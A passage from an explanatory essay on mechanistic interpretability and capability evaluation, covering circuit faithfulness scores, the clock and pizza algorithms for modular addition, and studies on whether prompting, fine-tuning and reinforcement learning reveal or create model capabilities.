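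Suppose that the full network scores the right answer 6 points above the wrong one, averaged over many sums. With everything ablated the gap is 1 point, and with only the circuit intact it is 5. Then

$$f = \frac{5 - 1}{6 - 1} = 0.8$$

Subtracting the baseline prevents the circuit from getting credit for the 1 point that the network would have without it.

$f$ can exceed 1, so it is not a true percentage, though people often read 0.8 as "80 percent of the behaviour". If the circuit alone produced a gap of 7 points, $f$ would be 1.2, because the ablated components had been reducing the gap. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores of 0.07 and 0.23 for two circuits in one model, and 3.48 for a circuit in another. The circuit that scored 3.48 is a poor imitation of its model, since its preference for the right answer is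 more than three times as strong as the model's. Even an average of exactly 1 could come from a circuit whose gap is too small on half of the inputs and too large on the rest.

Researchers also do the reverse and ablate the circuit while leaving everything else intact. If the behaviour survives, other parts of the network can also produce it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applied both checks to sixteen circuits of 20 neurons each, using prompts in the style of simple children's stories. On average, the circuits reproduced the model's prediction almost exactly, with a faithfulness of 1.01. Ablating the circuit cut the probability of the predicted word to a fifth or less in 11 of the 16 cases. For some prompts, a small circuit was enough to reproduce the prediction, but much of the probability remained after that circuit was ablated, which suggests redundant pathways.

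The score also depends on the kind of ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) retested the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to complete the sentence about John and Mary. Replacing activations with those from other prompts gave systematically lower scores than replacing them with averages. One likely reason is that an average over similar prompts still contains whatever the prompts have in common, so the circuit doesn't have to supply it. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the researchers say how they ablated the rest of the model.

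*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if its outputs match the network's, and explanatorily faithful if its steps match the network's intermediate activations. A stored table of sums would be behaviourally faithful to a model that calculates every sum correctly, but not explanatorily faithful.

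### Addition on a clock face

The best-known early success came with the network from the previous section that first memorised its sums and later formed a general procedure. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out that procedure in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*.

The network adds two numbers modulo 113, so for 60 + 70 it returns 17, the remainder when 130 is divided by 113. It is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads (units that each move information separately) and 512 neurons. Each number from 0 to 112 is its own token, so the input doesn't show that 6 comes after 5. The researchers trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it was right on nearly all the other pairs.

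A 12-hour clock does the same kind of addition with 12 in place of 113. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2 o'clock. This is correct because 9 + 5 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12.

The network has no dial, but it can represent a number $a$ by the coordinates of its point on a circle, $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$. The frequency $w$ is the angle for each unit, which is 30° on the clock. In the network it is

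$$w = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

where the whole number $k$ says how many times the numbers go round the circle before they start again.

To add two angles when only their coordinates are available, the network can use two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

On the clock, 9 has coordinates (0, −1) and 5 has coordinates (−0.87, 0.5). The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the position of 2 o'clock.

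The network must then turn this position into a score for every possible answer $c$. A third identity does that:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The network has already computed the terms with $a + b$, and the terms with $c$ are fixed numbers it can store in its output weights. On the clock, the score is 1 for 2 o'clock, 0.87 for 1 and 3 o'clock, and −1 for 8 o'clock, directly opposite.

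The right answer always gets the highest score. A cosine is never more than 1, and it equals 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. The angle here is

$$w(a+b-c) = 2\pi \cdot \frac{k(a+b-c)}{113}$$

so the fraction has to be a whole number. Because 113 is prime and $k$ is smaller than 113, that happens only if 113 divides $a + b - c$. Among the numbers from 0 to 112, the only such $c$ is the remainder of $a + b$. The argument would not work for every frequency on a real clock. With $k = 2$, each hour is 60°, and 2 o'clock and 8 o'clock fall on the same point.

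With one frequency, the right answer scores 1, but some other number is always just 1/113 of a turn away and scores 0.998. The network widens this gap by adding the cosines for five frequencies, $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. All five cosines are 1 at the right answer, but at least some are much lower at any other number. If the five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next-highest score would be about 2.6.

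### The evidence for the clock

The derivation shows that the method would work, but the researchers still had to show that the network uses it. They began with the weights that represent the input numbers. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six had notable strength in these weights, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five.

Ten combinations of neuron activations account for nearly all of what the output weights take from the neurons, one sine and one cosine for each of the five frequencies. These combinations closely matched $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$, which explained between 93 and 98 percent of their variance. A sum of five cosines of the form $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ explained 95 percent of the variance in the final scores.

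The strongest evidence comes from interventions. The table shows how they affect the loss, a measure of error that is close to zero when the network assigns almost all the probability to the right answer.

| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten combinations of neuron activations | 0.00000012 |
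| Keep only the five frequencies in the final scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten combinations and keep the rest | 5.27 |

Guessing at random among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73, so the network does worse than chance without the ten combinations. Removing any one of the five frequencies also raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did not raise it.

The network improves when the researchers delete everything their account leaves out, which is good evidence that the deleted part does nothing useful. It also means that the account describes a slightly tidier network than the real one. Predicting the real network's exact scores would require accounting for the remaining 5 percent of the variance.

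Nanda and colleagues found broadly similar results for other prime numbers and for networks with more layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts that networks can also learn a different algorithm for the same task, nicknamed "pizza" to distinguish it from this "clock" algorithm.

### Mechanisms and sketches

Philosophers of biology have a standard for judging such accounts. In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised so that they regularly take a system from a starting condition to an end condition. In the clock network, the entities are the input weights, attention heads, neurons and output weights. The activities are representing numbers as angles, multiplying sines and cosines, and comparing the result with each possible answer. This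 standard is stricter than Cummins's, which a researcher can meet by breaking a capacity into simpler ones without finding out which part performs each.

Machamer, Darden and Craver call an account with missing stages a **sketch**. A verb can easily hide a missing stage. Until someone finds the components that do the combining and shows how they do it, "the model combines the estimate with the last digit" only names a step that must happen somewhere.

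The clock account is nearly complete by this standard, though the multiplication is its least explicit stage. Each neuron adds up its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero, which is not an obvious way to multiply two numbers. Nanda and colleagues show that two attention heads and most of the neurons fit formulas containing the required products. This is better evidence that the products are present than of how the neurons produce them.

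In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should study trained networks the way biologists study organisms. They describe three activities. Decomposition breaks a behaviour into simpler functions, localisation assigns each function to a part of the network, and recomposition rebuilds the system from what the researchers think they have learned.

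Kästner and Crook's example is a set of neurons that detect curves in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Chris Olah and colleagues traced the neurons' connections back through five layers and found that early neurons detect short edges, later ones assemble these into lines and slight curves, and the last ones combine those into full curves. To check whether the curve detectors instead recognised a few particular curved objects, Olah's team tested artificial curves with different colours and fillings, and the detectors still responded. The researchers then set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following their description, and it responded to images much as the original did. A few sentences were enough to describe the original circuit, which has about 50,000 weights. Kästner and Crook regard the rebuilding as a severe test, because a wrong description would probably have produced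 a circuit that behaved differently.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn the same ideal into a definition. They say that a mechanistic explanation of a network must have four properties:

- **Model-level.** It explains the network itself, and not the larger system with its sampling method and tools.
- **Ontic.** It refers to things that really exist in the network, and not to a convenient fiction that happens to predict well.
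- **Causal-mechanistic.** It follows the process from input to output without unexplained gaps.
- **Falsifiable.** An experiment could show that it is wrong.

The clock account meets the last condition because the network might have kept working without the five frequencies. The first condition limits what any circuit can explain about capabilities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that capability tests usually measure whole systems, so if a model gets its sums right by calling a calculator, a circuit inside the model can explain how the model calls the calculator but not how the calculator arrives at 57.

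The requirement that an explanation have no gaps is harder to apply, because every explanation stops at some level of detail. Kästner and Crook hold that an explanation can be useful without going down to individual weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise say that how precise an explanation should be depends on its purpose, and that guaranteeing safety takes more precision than crude steering. An incomplete explanation can show that a process contributes to the model's answers, but it can't rule out that other processes contribute too.

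### Large models in 2026

Most circuit accounts of large models are still sketches in this sense. Barez and colleagues report in their November 2026 survey that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in a behaviour. A circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. Most methods trace how a model chooses a single token, so behaviours that unfold over many tokens, such as writing a proof, remain hard to explain. Some methods first replace the model's perceptron layers with an approximate substitute that is easier to read, and a circuit in the substitute may cover only part of what the original does.

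Researchers have detailed accounts of some narrow behaviours. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers to get 14, and only then converts 14 into February. It does not move around a circle of months in the way the small network moves around a circle of 113 numbers, even though earlier work had shown that it represents the months as points on a circle.

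Feucht and colleagues found this with the swapping test of causal abstraction. When they replaced the month in one question with the month from another just before the perceptron block in layer 18, the model gave the answer for the new month more than 95 percent of the time. Just after the block, the success rate of this swap fell by about 80 percentage points, while swaps of the resulting month began to work. The block had evidently used the inputs to compute the result. The researchers identified 28 neurons in the block, about 0.2 percent of its total, that compute the sum.

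This account has gaps too. To change the answer by replacing the sum in layer 18, the researchers had to write the new value at ten times the normal strength. They suggest the features they found may not be enough to override what later layers compute.

It is unclear how much further such work can go. Kästner and Crook consider the objection that a model like GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, is too complex to explain. They reply that researchers look for patterns that involve many weights and recur across the network, and can automate part of the search. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explicitly name the assumption behind this hope the principle of explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. The clock and the curve detectors support the conjecture for two simple tasks, but these may be the cases in which it was most likely to hold.

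### What a circuit adds to a score

The clock network would score close to 100 percent on a test, but the score would not explain why it succeeds on pairs that were not in its training data. The circuit explains this because it applies the same procedure to every pair. It also helps explain why the memorised answers eventually disappeared, since training penalised large weights and the general procedure needed smaller ones.

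We can also use an account of the process to predict where the network should fail. In the clock network, with the five frequencies counted equally, the right answer scores 5, an answer that is off by 16 scores 2.6, and an answer that is off by one scores about −2. If someone disturbed the network slightly, its first mistakes should therefore be numbers well away from the right one, whereas a person who slips in mental arithmetic is often off by one.

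Kästner and Crook give a more practical example, in which CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and implies that other labels will cause similar ones.

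Researchers can also use the circuit to predict what would break the capability. In the clock network, removing any of the five frequencies would break it, but a tester who saw only the answers would have no reason to suspect that frequencies were involved. Such predictions are less reliable in large models. Barez and colleagues warn that correctly explaining a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour, partly because other components may compensate for the one that a researcher removes.

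Finally, researchers can find out whether a model uses the same components for two tasks, which correlations between benchmark scores could not settle. Feucht and colleagues found that the same 28 neurons are used for sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. When they copied the internal result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they copied the result of a month question into an unrelated sum, the model printed the number they expected in over 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never printed a month. A similar experiment on Kimi K3.1 Pro could test whether it uses the same components for hacking as for programming.

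The same method shows which step caused a wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B fails on questions such as "What month is twenty months after October?", where the sum is 30 and the answer is June. Feucht and colleagues took the model's internal results from month questions it had answered wrongly and copied them into ordinary sums. The model then gave the correct total 63 percent of the time. In those cases it had added correctly on the month question but failed to turn the total into a month. A tester who saw only the answer would have marked the whole question as a failure.

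## Whether prompting and training reveal a capability or create it

When Llama 3.1 8B added correctly and then printed the wrong month, it could do more than its answer showed. Testers often see something similar without looking inside the model, when it fails a question and then succeeds after someone rewords it. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) points out that the new wording may not help with an equivalent version of the same task. When a better prompt does work, it is also unclear whether it brings out something the model could already do or teaches the model to do it.

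Anwar and colleagues describe a case in which it is hard to decide whether a prompt revealed a capability or created one. A model can add but cannot multiply until the prompt explains exhaustively, with worked examples, how to multiply by repeated addition.

### Teaching multiplication in a prompt

Suppose the model gets 23 × 34 wrong without the instructions in its prompt, but returns the right answer, 782, with them. Its weights are the same in both cases.

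If a capability is reliable success under some set of background conditions, the instructions are one such condition, so the model could multiply before anyone wrote them. This is odd, because a woman who would speak French after a year of lessons is able to learn French, but nobody would say she can already speak it. The definition credits a model with everything a prompt could teach it, which may be a great deal. Anwar and colleagues cite a proof that a fairly small transformer with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function, given the right prompt. The proof relies on specially constructed weights and unrealistically long prompts, and nobody knows whether ordinary training produces such a model. If it did, that model would be able to do nearly anything under some prompt. Someone who defines capabilities by success can avoid this by excluding prompts that contain the method,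 but then the model doesn't count as able to multiply, so whether it has the capability depends on which prompts the definition permits.

On the network view, the tester has two multiplication scores, one with the instructions and one without. The score with instructions should correlate with a model's scores for addition and for following long directions. The score without them might depend more on whether the model has learned multiplication tables. If the correlations differ in this way, the two scores measure different constructs, and it is a mistake to ask which is the model's real ability to multiply.

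On the process view, whether the instructions reveal a capability depends on how the model arrives at 782. They do if they activate components that could already multiply. If the model instead carries out each written step with the components it uses for addition, the method is in the prompt, and the model contributes only adding and following directions.

A deliberate mistake in the instructions could help show whether a model is merely following them or has another way to multiply. Suppose the instructions include one extra addition of 34. A model that merely follows them should return 816. If the model returns the correct product, 782, it probably has another way to multiply. An answer of 816 would be inconclusive, because a model that can multiply might still follow the instructions.

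Anwar and colleagues suggest that information theory might help separate revealed capabilities from learned ones. The length of a prompt roughly limits how much information it can give the model. A single token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries about 17 bits, since $\log_2 150{,}000 \approx 17.2$, which is far too little to describe how to multiply. If adding one word makes a model succeed, the method must have come from the weights. A page of instructions could contain the whole method.

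So there is a fact about what a model would do under each prompt, even if no one tries it. Someone who says the model "can multiply" hasn't specified which of these facts they mean.

### Image models that could do more than they were asked

An early experiment with small image generators showed that a capability can exist before ordinary prompts bring it out. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained models to draw circles of a requested colour and size. The training images showed large red, large blue and small red circles. The researchers then tested whether the models could draw small blue circles, which were not in the training images.

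They saved copies of each model during training and asked each copy for a small blue circle in three ways: with a plain request, with a request for a more intense blue, and by adding the component that represents blue to the model's internal representation of the request.

With plain requests, some of the five runs reached nearly 100 percent accuracy after about 8,000 training steps, and the others did not reach it. With either of the other methods, all five runs succeeded from about 6,000 steps onward.

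The intervention does not seem to have supplied the missing capability, because it failed on copies from before about 6,000 steps and so could not produce small blue circles by itself. The researchers also took the part of a finished model that reads the request and put it into earlier copies of that model. Those copies began to respond to plain requests at about the point in training where the other methods had started to work. Between 6,000 and 8,000 steps, the models apparently lacked only a connection between the request and a process they already had.

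Park and colleagues found the same gap with photographs of faces. A model trained without images of women with hats did not produce one from a plain request in two million training steps. Intervening on its internal representations did produce such images, with accuracy rising at around 500,000 steps.

The process view and the reliable-success view lead to the same conclusion here, because an exaggerated request is just another input on which the model reliably succeeds. A tester would date the capability to step 8,000 only by insisting on the plain request. Park and colleagues only hypothesize that generative models in general have such hidden capabilities, because most of their evidence comes from artificial data.

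### Fine-tuning that keeps the old mechanism

The same question arises for fine-tuning, the further training of a trained model on a smaller set of examples. In 2023 Samyak Jain and colleagues gave small transformers artificial skills, such as counting a letter in a string, and then fine-tuned the models until the skills no longer showed in their answers. Most of the original mechanism remained. Fine-tuning had added a small change on top of it, which the researchers called a wrapper, and a little more training on a related task restored the skill.

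In 2024 Nikhil Prakash and colleagues compared Llama 7B with fine-tuned versions of it, including one trained on arithmetic. The models read a list of boxes and their contents, then had to say what a particular box contained. The arithmetic version did better than the original, although its extra training had not been about boxes, and it used essentially the same circuit. When the researchers copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the original, the original improved too. Much of the gain came from components that track the position of the correct box.

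Fine-tuning thus hid a mechanism in one study and strengthened one in the other. But Llama 7B could already do the box task fairly well, so the comparison cannot show what fine-tuning does when there is no mechanism to strengthen. Later research has examined this more directly, for both prompts and training.

### Why one wording works and another fails

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for what different prompts for the same task have in common inside a model. Some prompts were instructions, such as "The capital city of Japan is". Others only gave examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". When they asked Llama 3.1 8B for the opposites of the same set of words, its accuracy varied by a factor of four depending on the prompt.

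Yang and colleagues translated the output of each attention head into the words it most resembled. For both prompts, one head in layer 16 gave "cities" and "towns". They call such units lexical task heads, because their output describes the task rather than the answer. Later heads retrieve "Tokyo". Across 17 simple tasks, prompts with instructions and prompts with examples shared an average of 73 percent of their lexical task heads.

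This overlap depends on a generous definition, under which a head qualified if at least one of its ten closest words described the task in at least 10 percent of the prompts of a given style. The interventions are better evidence. The researchers averaged the heads' activations over many prompts, to keep information about the task but not about any particular answer, and copied them into prompts that contained only "Japan:". Activations from instructions and from examples had similar effects, while activations from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not help. The heads accounted for 10 to 90 percent of performance, depending on the task.

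These heads were less active on prompts that failed, and increasing their activation made some of those prompts work. An ambiguous prompt can also activate a competing task. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge", because North Korea is both the Hwasong-6 missile's producer and its country.

For these tasks, better wording mostly reveals what the model can do, because the prompt and the intervention select which stored fact the model retrieves, and neither contains "Tokyo" or "Dodge". Multiplication by written instructions may be different because the prompt contains the method. Yang and colleagues limit their account to tasks with simple names, and the low end of their range shows that these heads are a small part of the explanation for some tasks.

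### Reinforcement learning and repeated tries

The sharpest argument over what training adds has been about reinforcement learning, a standard way to improve a model's reasoning. In the form under debate, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the share of problems that models solved within $k$ tries before and after reinforcement learning. On mathematics, programming and questions about images, the trained models did better with one try, but the base models caught up and overtook them as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved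 in one try rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved within 256 tries fell.

An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 1 percent of tries. Within 256 tries, its chance of solving either one is

$$1 - 0.99^{256} \approx 92\%$$

Training raises the model's success rate to 60 percent on one problem and lowers it to 0.01 percent on the other. Its average success rate on a single try rises from 1 to 30 percent. Within 256 tries, the model is now almost certain to solve the first problem but has only a 2.5 percent chance of solving the second, so the average falls from 92 to 51 percent.

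Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes existing successes more frequent and adds no new reasoning. To check whether the base model was only guessing, they read its reasoning for 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it solved and found at least one valid solution for 24. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Their claim that the trained model's solutions were already probable for the base model has less support because that analysis covered only two problems.

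Distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, gave a different result. A distilled model stayed well ahead of its base model even at large $k$. Distillation resembles the prompt that teaches multiplication, because in both cases the method comes from outside the model.

Whether the base model "already had" the ability depends on how many tries count. Yue and colleagues argue that 128 or 1,024 tries are feasible in practice. This limit is sensible, but it is a matter of convention. A model that solves a problem once in 256 tries has little of the reliability people usually mean by "can", and training that makes it succeed most of the time gives users something they did not have.

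### Selecting, improving and combining

In one series of replies, researchers tried to identify what reinforcement learning needs to go further. If every attempt at a problem fails, training has no success to make more probable. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will succeed at least once in eight attempts only 7.7 percent of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limit to this missing signal and argues that a planned sequence of training problems can overcome it. It also proposes counting the boundary as moved if previously unsolved problems become solvable within the same large number of tries.

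Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled what the model had learned beforehand. They used arithmetic modulo 11, with made-up symbols in place of the numbers so that the model could rely less on arithmetic it already knew. In some problems the model had to apply a series of steps to a number, and in others it had to work backwards from the result to the starting number. For example, if adding 3 and then 1 to an unknown number gives 3, subtracting 1 and then 3 from the result gives −1, which is 10 modulo 11.

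The researchers first taught some copies of a small model to work forwards, some to work backwards, and some to do either. They then used reinforcement learning to train the copies on longer problems. The table gives the percentage of these longer problems that each copy solved.

| Methods taught | Kind of problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | Find the start | 38.9 | 96.0 |
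| Backwards only | Find the result | 11.9 | 11.6 |
| Both | Find the start | 27.1 | 94.1 |
| Both | Find the result | 64.3 | 97.1 |

The copies that could use both methods learned which to use for which problem. Those that could use only one improved at the problems it suited and made no progress on the rest. Reinforcement learning selected and improved methods, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new ones appear.

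They also gave the models chains of three to five problems, each depending on the last answer. Reinforcement learning helped only the models that had already seen chains of two, even though the others had every skill the chains required. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this result is in tension with a 2025 study by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills they already had.

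*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared training on single operations with training on sequences of them. A single operation might insert 4 into the list [1, 2, 3], and a sequence might insert one number, delete another and insert a third. Models trained on single operations improved at those but gained little on sequences, while models trained on sequences improved at sequences and largely kept or improved their skill at single operations.

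Part of the reason is that errors accumulate. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time completes 30 steps correctly only about 55 percent of the time. He et al. add that training on single operations may not cover the intermediate states a model reaches during a sequence.

These results can be reconciled if reinforcement learning teaches a model to combine skills only when the model already succeeds at it occasionally, though none of these studies establishes that. In the multiplication case, they suggest that the model's ability to add did not already include the ability to multiply, because a model that can add can't necessarily chain many additions together.

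### Borrowing four percent of the words

The newest of these results complicates the measure that began the dispute. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write solutions to 120 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. They used the token preferred by its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed, which was at about 4 percent of positions.

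In their main run, the base model solved 10.0 percent of problems in one try, the trained model 19.3 percent, and the base model with borrowed tokens 18.4 percent. The borrowed tokens thus recovered about nine-tenths of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, raised its score to 13.2 percent, which recovered about a third of the gain. A single word cannot teach a model competition mathematics, so in this case the base model must already have had whatever the word brought out.

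The rest is harder to classify. At about 6,200 tokens per solution, 4 percent is about 250 tokens, which can carry a lot of information. The choice of token also mattered. When the software kept the same opening word but used the base model's own preferred token at the points of disagreement, the model solved only 14.7 percent. Rules that inserted "Wait", which the trained model often uses when checking its work, made the base model worse.

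A larger run measured success within 256 tries, again in percent:

| Model | Tries | Base | After reinforcement learning | Base with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 19.8 | 28.3 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 256 | 68.3 | 66.8 | 72.5 |

The trained models' lead over the base models disappeared at 256 tries, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. But inserting the trained models' choices into the base models' writing solved more problems than either model did alone. For Qwen3-4B, this advantage is statistically clear over the trained model but not quite over the base model. A trained model's own success within many tries can therefore understate what it learned in training.

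Zhang and colleagues do not claim that reinforcement learning creates solutions the base model could never produce. No finite number of tries could establish that. The scores at 256 tries may also include lucky guesses, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the right one within 256 tries about 23 percent of the time.

In the models studied, which have at most 32 billion weights, the evidence suggests that standard reinforcement learning mostly selects and strengthens abilities the model already has. It is still unclear whether it also teaches new combinations. None of the studies tested the base versions of the much stronger systems that proved open conjectures in 2026, so the conclusion may not hold for them.

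### Claims that a capability is absent

Because an untried prompt might always work, tests can only limit how often a model succeeds under given conditions. Suppose a model fails in 300 independent trials. The highest success rate $p$ compatible with this result, at 95 percent confidence, is given by

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05$$

so $p$ is about 1 percent. Even under the same conditions, that is not zero. A model with a true success rate of 0.5 percent would fail all 300 trials 22 percent of the time, and would succeed about 50 times in 10,000 uses.

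The limit of 1 percent also applies only to the conditions tested. Even if the face model that Park and colleagues studied had failed 300,000 plain requests for a woman with a hat, the intervention would still have worked. More trials of the same kind make the estimate more precise but don't extend it to other prompts.

A circuit could in principle support a stronger claim, because the weights are the same for every prompt. Suppose researchers proved that nothing a network computes from the second number in a sum can affect its answer, wherever that number appears in the prompt. Then no prompt could make the network add, including prompts nobody had thought of.

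No circuit study has yet established anything of this kind for a broad capability such as planning or programming. Attention moves different information in different prompts, so a connection that is idle in every tested prompt may become active in an untested one. Researchers also miss pathways. When lexical task heads account for only 10 percent of performance, most of the mechanism must be elsewhere. There is also no complete list of the processes that would count as planning, so ruling out one process does not rule out the others.

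Researchers might examine every circuit in a model and correctly report that none multiplies, yet the model might still multiply after reading instructions for doing so. To show that it can't, they would also have to prove that no prompt could combine its general skills to perform multiplication. That proof might no longer apply after fine-tuning, which would change the weights.

AI companies have to make release decisions without such proofs. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits to approximating the full capability that the people it is worried about could extract from a model. Its testers should use the most capable settings, the best supporting software available, and a version of the model that almost never refuses the test questions on safety grounds. How much effort they put in depends on the access outsiders will have. For example, if OpenAI plans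 to release the weights, the tests should include fine-tuning. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, and says it will reassess as methods improve.

This procedure can show that a serious effort failed to bring out a capability, which is weaker evidence than showing that the model lacks it. It also makes it less important for safety whether training reveals a capability or creates it. If a week of fine-tuning gives a model a dangerous skill, people who can download the weights can get that skill in a week, whether the training uncovered it or taught it.

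## Whether one capability name picks out one mechanism

Anyone who searches a network for its multiplication circuit assumes that the network multiplies with a single mechanism. People distinguish multiplication from addition by what they do to numbers, but a network's components need not be divided the same way. The network might use several mechanisms to multiply, and any of these could also be used for addition or other tasks.

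### Clock and pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add modulo 59, much as Nanda and colleagues had done with 113. The networks they compared got every test sum right but did not all use the same method.

Some networks used the clock algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which adds the angles of two points on a circle by multiplying their coordinates. Others also placed the numbers on a circle, but took the point halfway between the two. On a 12-hour dial, the point halfway between 9 and 5 lies on the straight line that joins 1 o'clock and 7 o'clock. The midpoints of 8 and 6, of 12 and 2, and of every other pair whose sum is 2 o'clock lie on the same line. Each of the twelve possible answers has its own line through the centre, and the lines cut the dial into slices, which is why Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm.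 To find the answer, the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on.

A midpoint can be on either side of the centre, so the network has to treat both ends of a line through the centre alike. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to compute with neurons that replace negative totals with zero. If one neuron receives $x$ and another receives $-x$, their outputs add up to $|x|$. The multiplication in the clock algorithm is harder to build from such neurons, and networks that use this algorithm rely on attention to multiply.

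The two algorithms give each possible answer $c$ these scores, where $w$ is the angle for each unit:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On the dial, it is 1 for 7 + 7 and 0.5 for 9 + 5. It is zero for 10 + 4, because 10 and 4 are opposite each other. Their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross, so a pizza network with only this circle could not answer 10 + 4. No two of 59 evenly spaced numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close, and the networks make up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

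Zhong and colleagues used these differences to tell the algorithms apart, and compared two networks in detail:

- **Scores.** In a pizza network, the right answer's score should depend on how far apart the two numbers are. Among pairs with the same difference, it varied only 17 percent as much as it did overall in one network, and 85 percent as much in the other.
- **Sensitivity to each number.** The pizza algorithm uses only the midpoint, so a small change to the first number's representation should have the same effect as the same change to the second's. The two effects had a similarity of 99 percent in the first network and 33 percent in the second.
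- **A single circle.** When the researchers left the first network only one circle, its accuracy fell to 33 percent, and to zero for pairs with certain differences. The pizza formula then explained 99 percent of the variance in its scores, and the clock formula 75 percent.

The first of these tests requires access only to the scores the network gives its answers, not to its internals. A tester who saw only the printed answers could not have told the two networks apart, because both were always right.

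The algorithm a network learned depended on its design. Networks with ordinary attention mostly learned the clock, and networks whose attention treated every position alike learned the pizza. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these extremes, the algorithm that networks learned changed abruptly, though a few networks may have combined the two. Many networks learned neither algorithm. Only 34 percent of one-layer networks, and 6 to 12 percent of networks with two to four layers, represented the numbers on clean circles. Zhong and colleagues left the other algorithms for future study.

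Whether the clock and the pizza count as two mechanisms depends on how detailed the description is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, the only hour from 1 to 12 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and also when divided by 4 is 2. In the networks, each group of neurons boosts answers at a regular spacing, such as about every fourth number, and the right answer is the one that all the groups boost. The clock and the pizza are the same algorithm at this level of description, but different algorithms if the description includes how neurons combine the inputs.

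### Three accounts of 36 + 59

Researchers disagree about the mechanism large language models use for ordinary addition. Three accounts give different explanations of how a model gets from 36 + 59 to 95.

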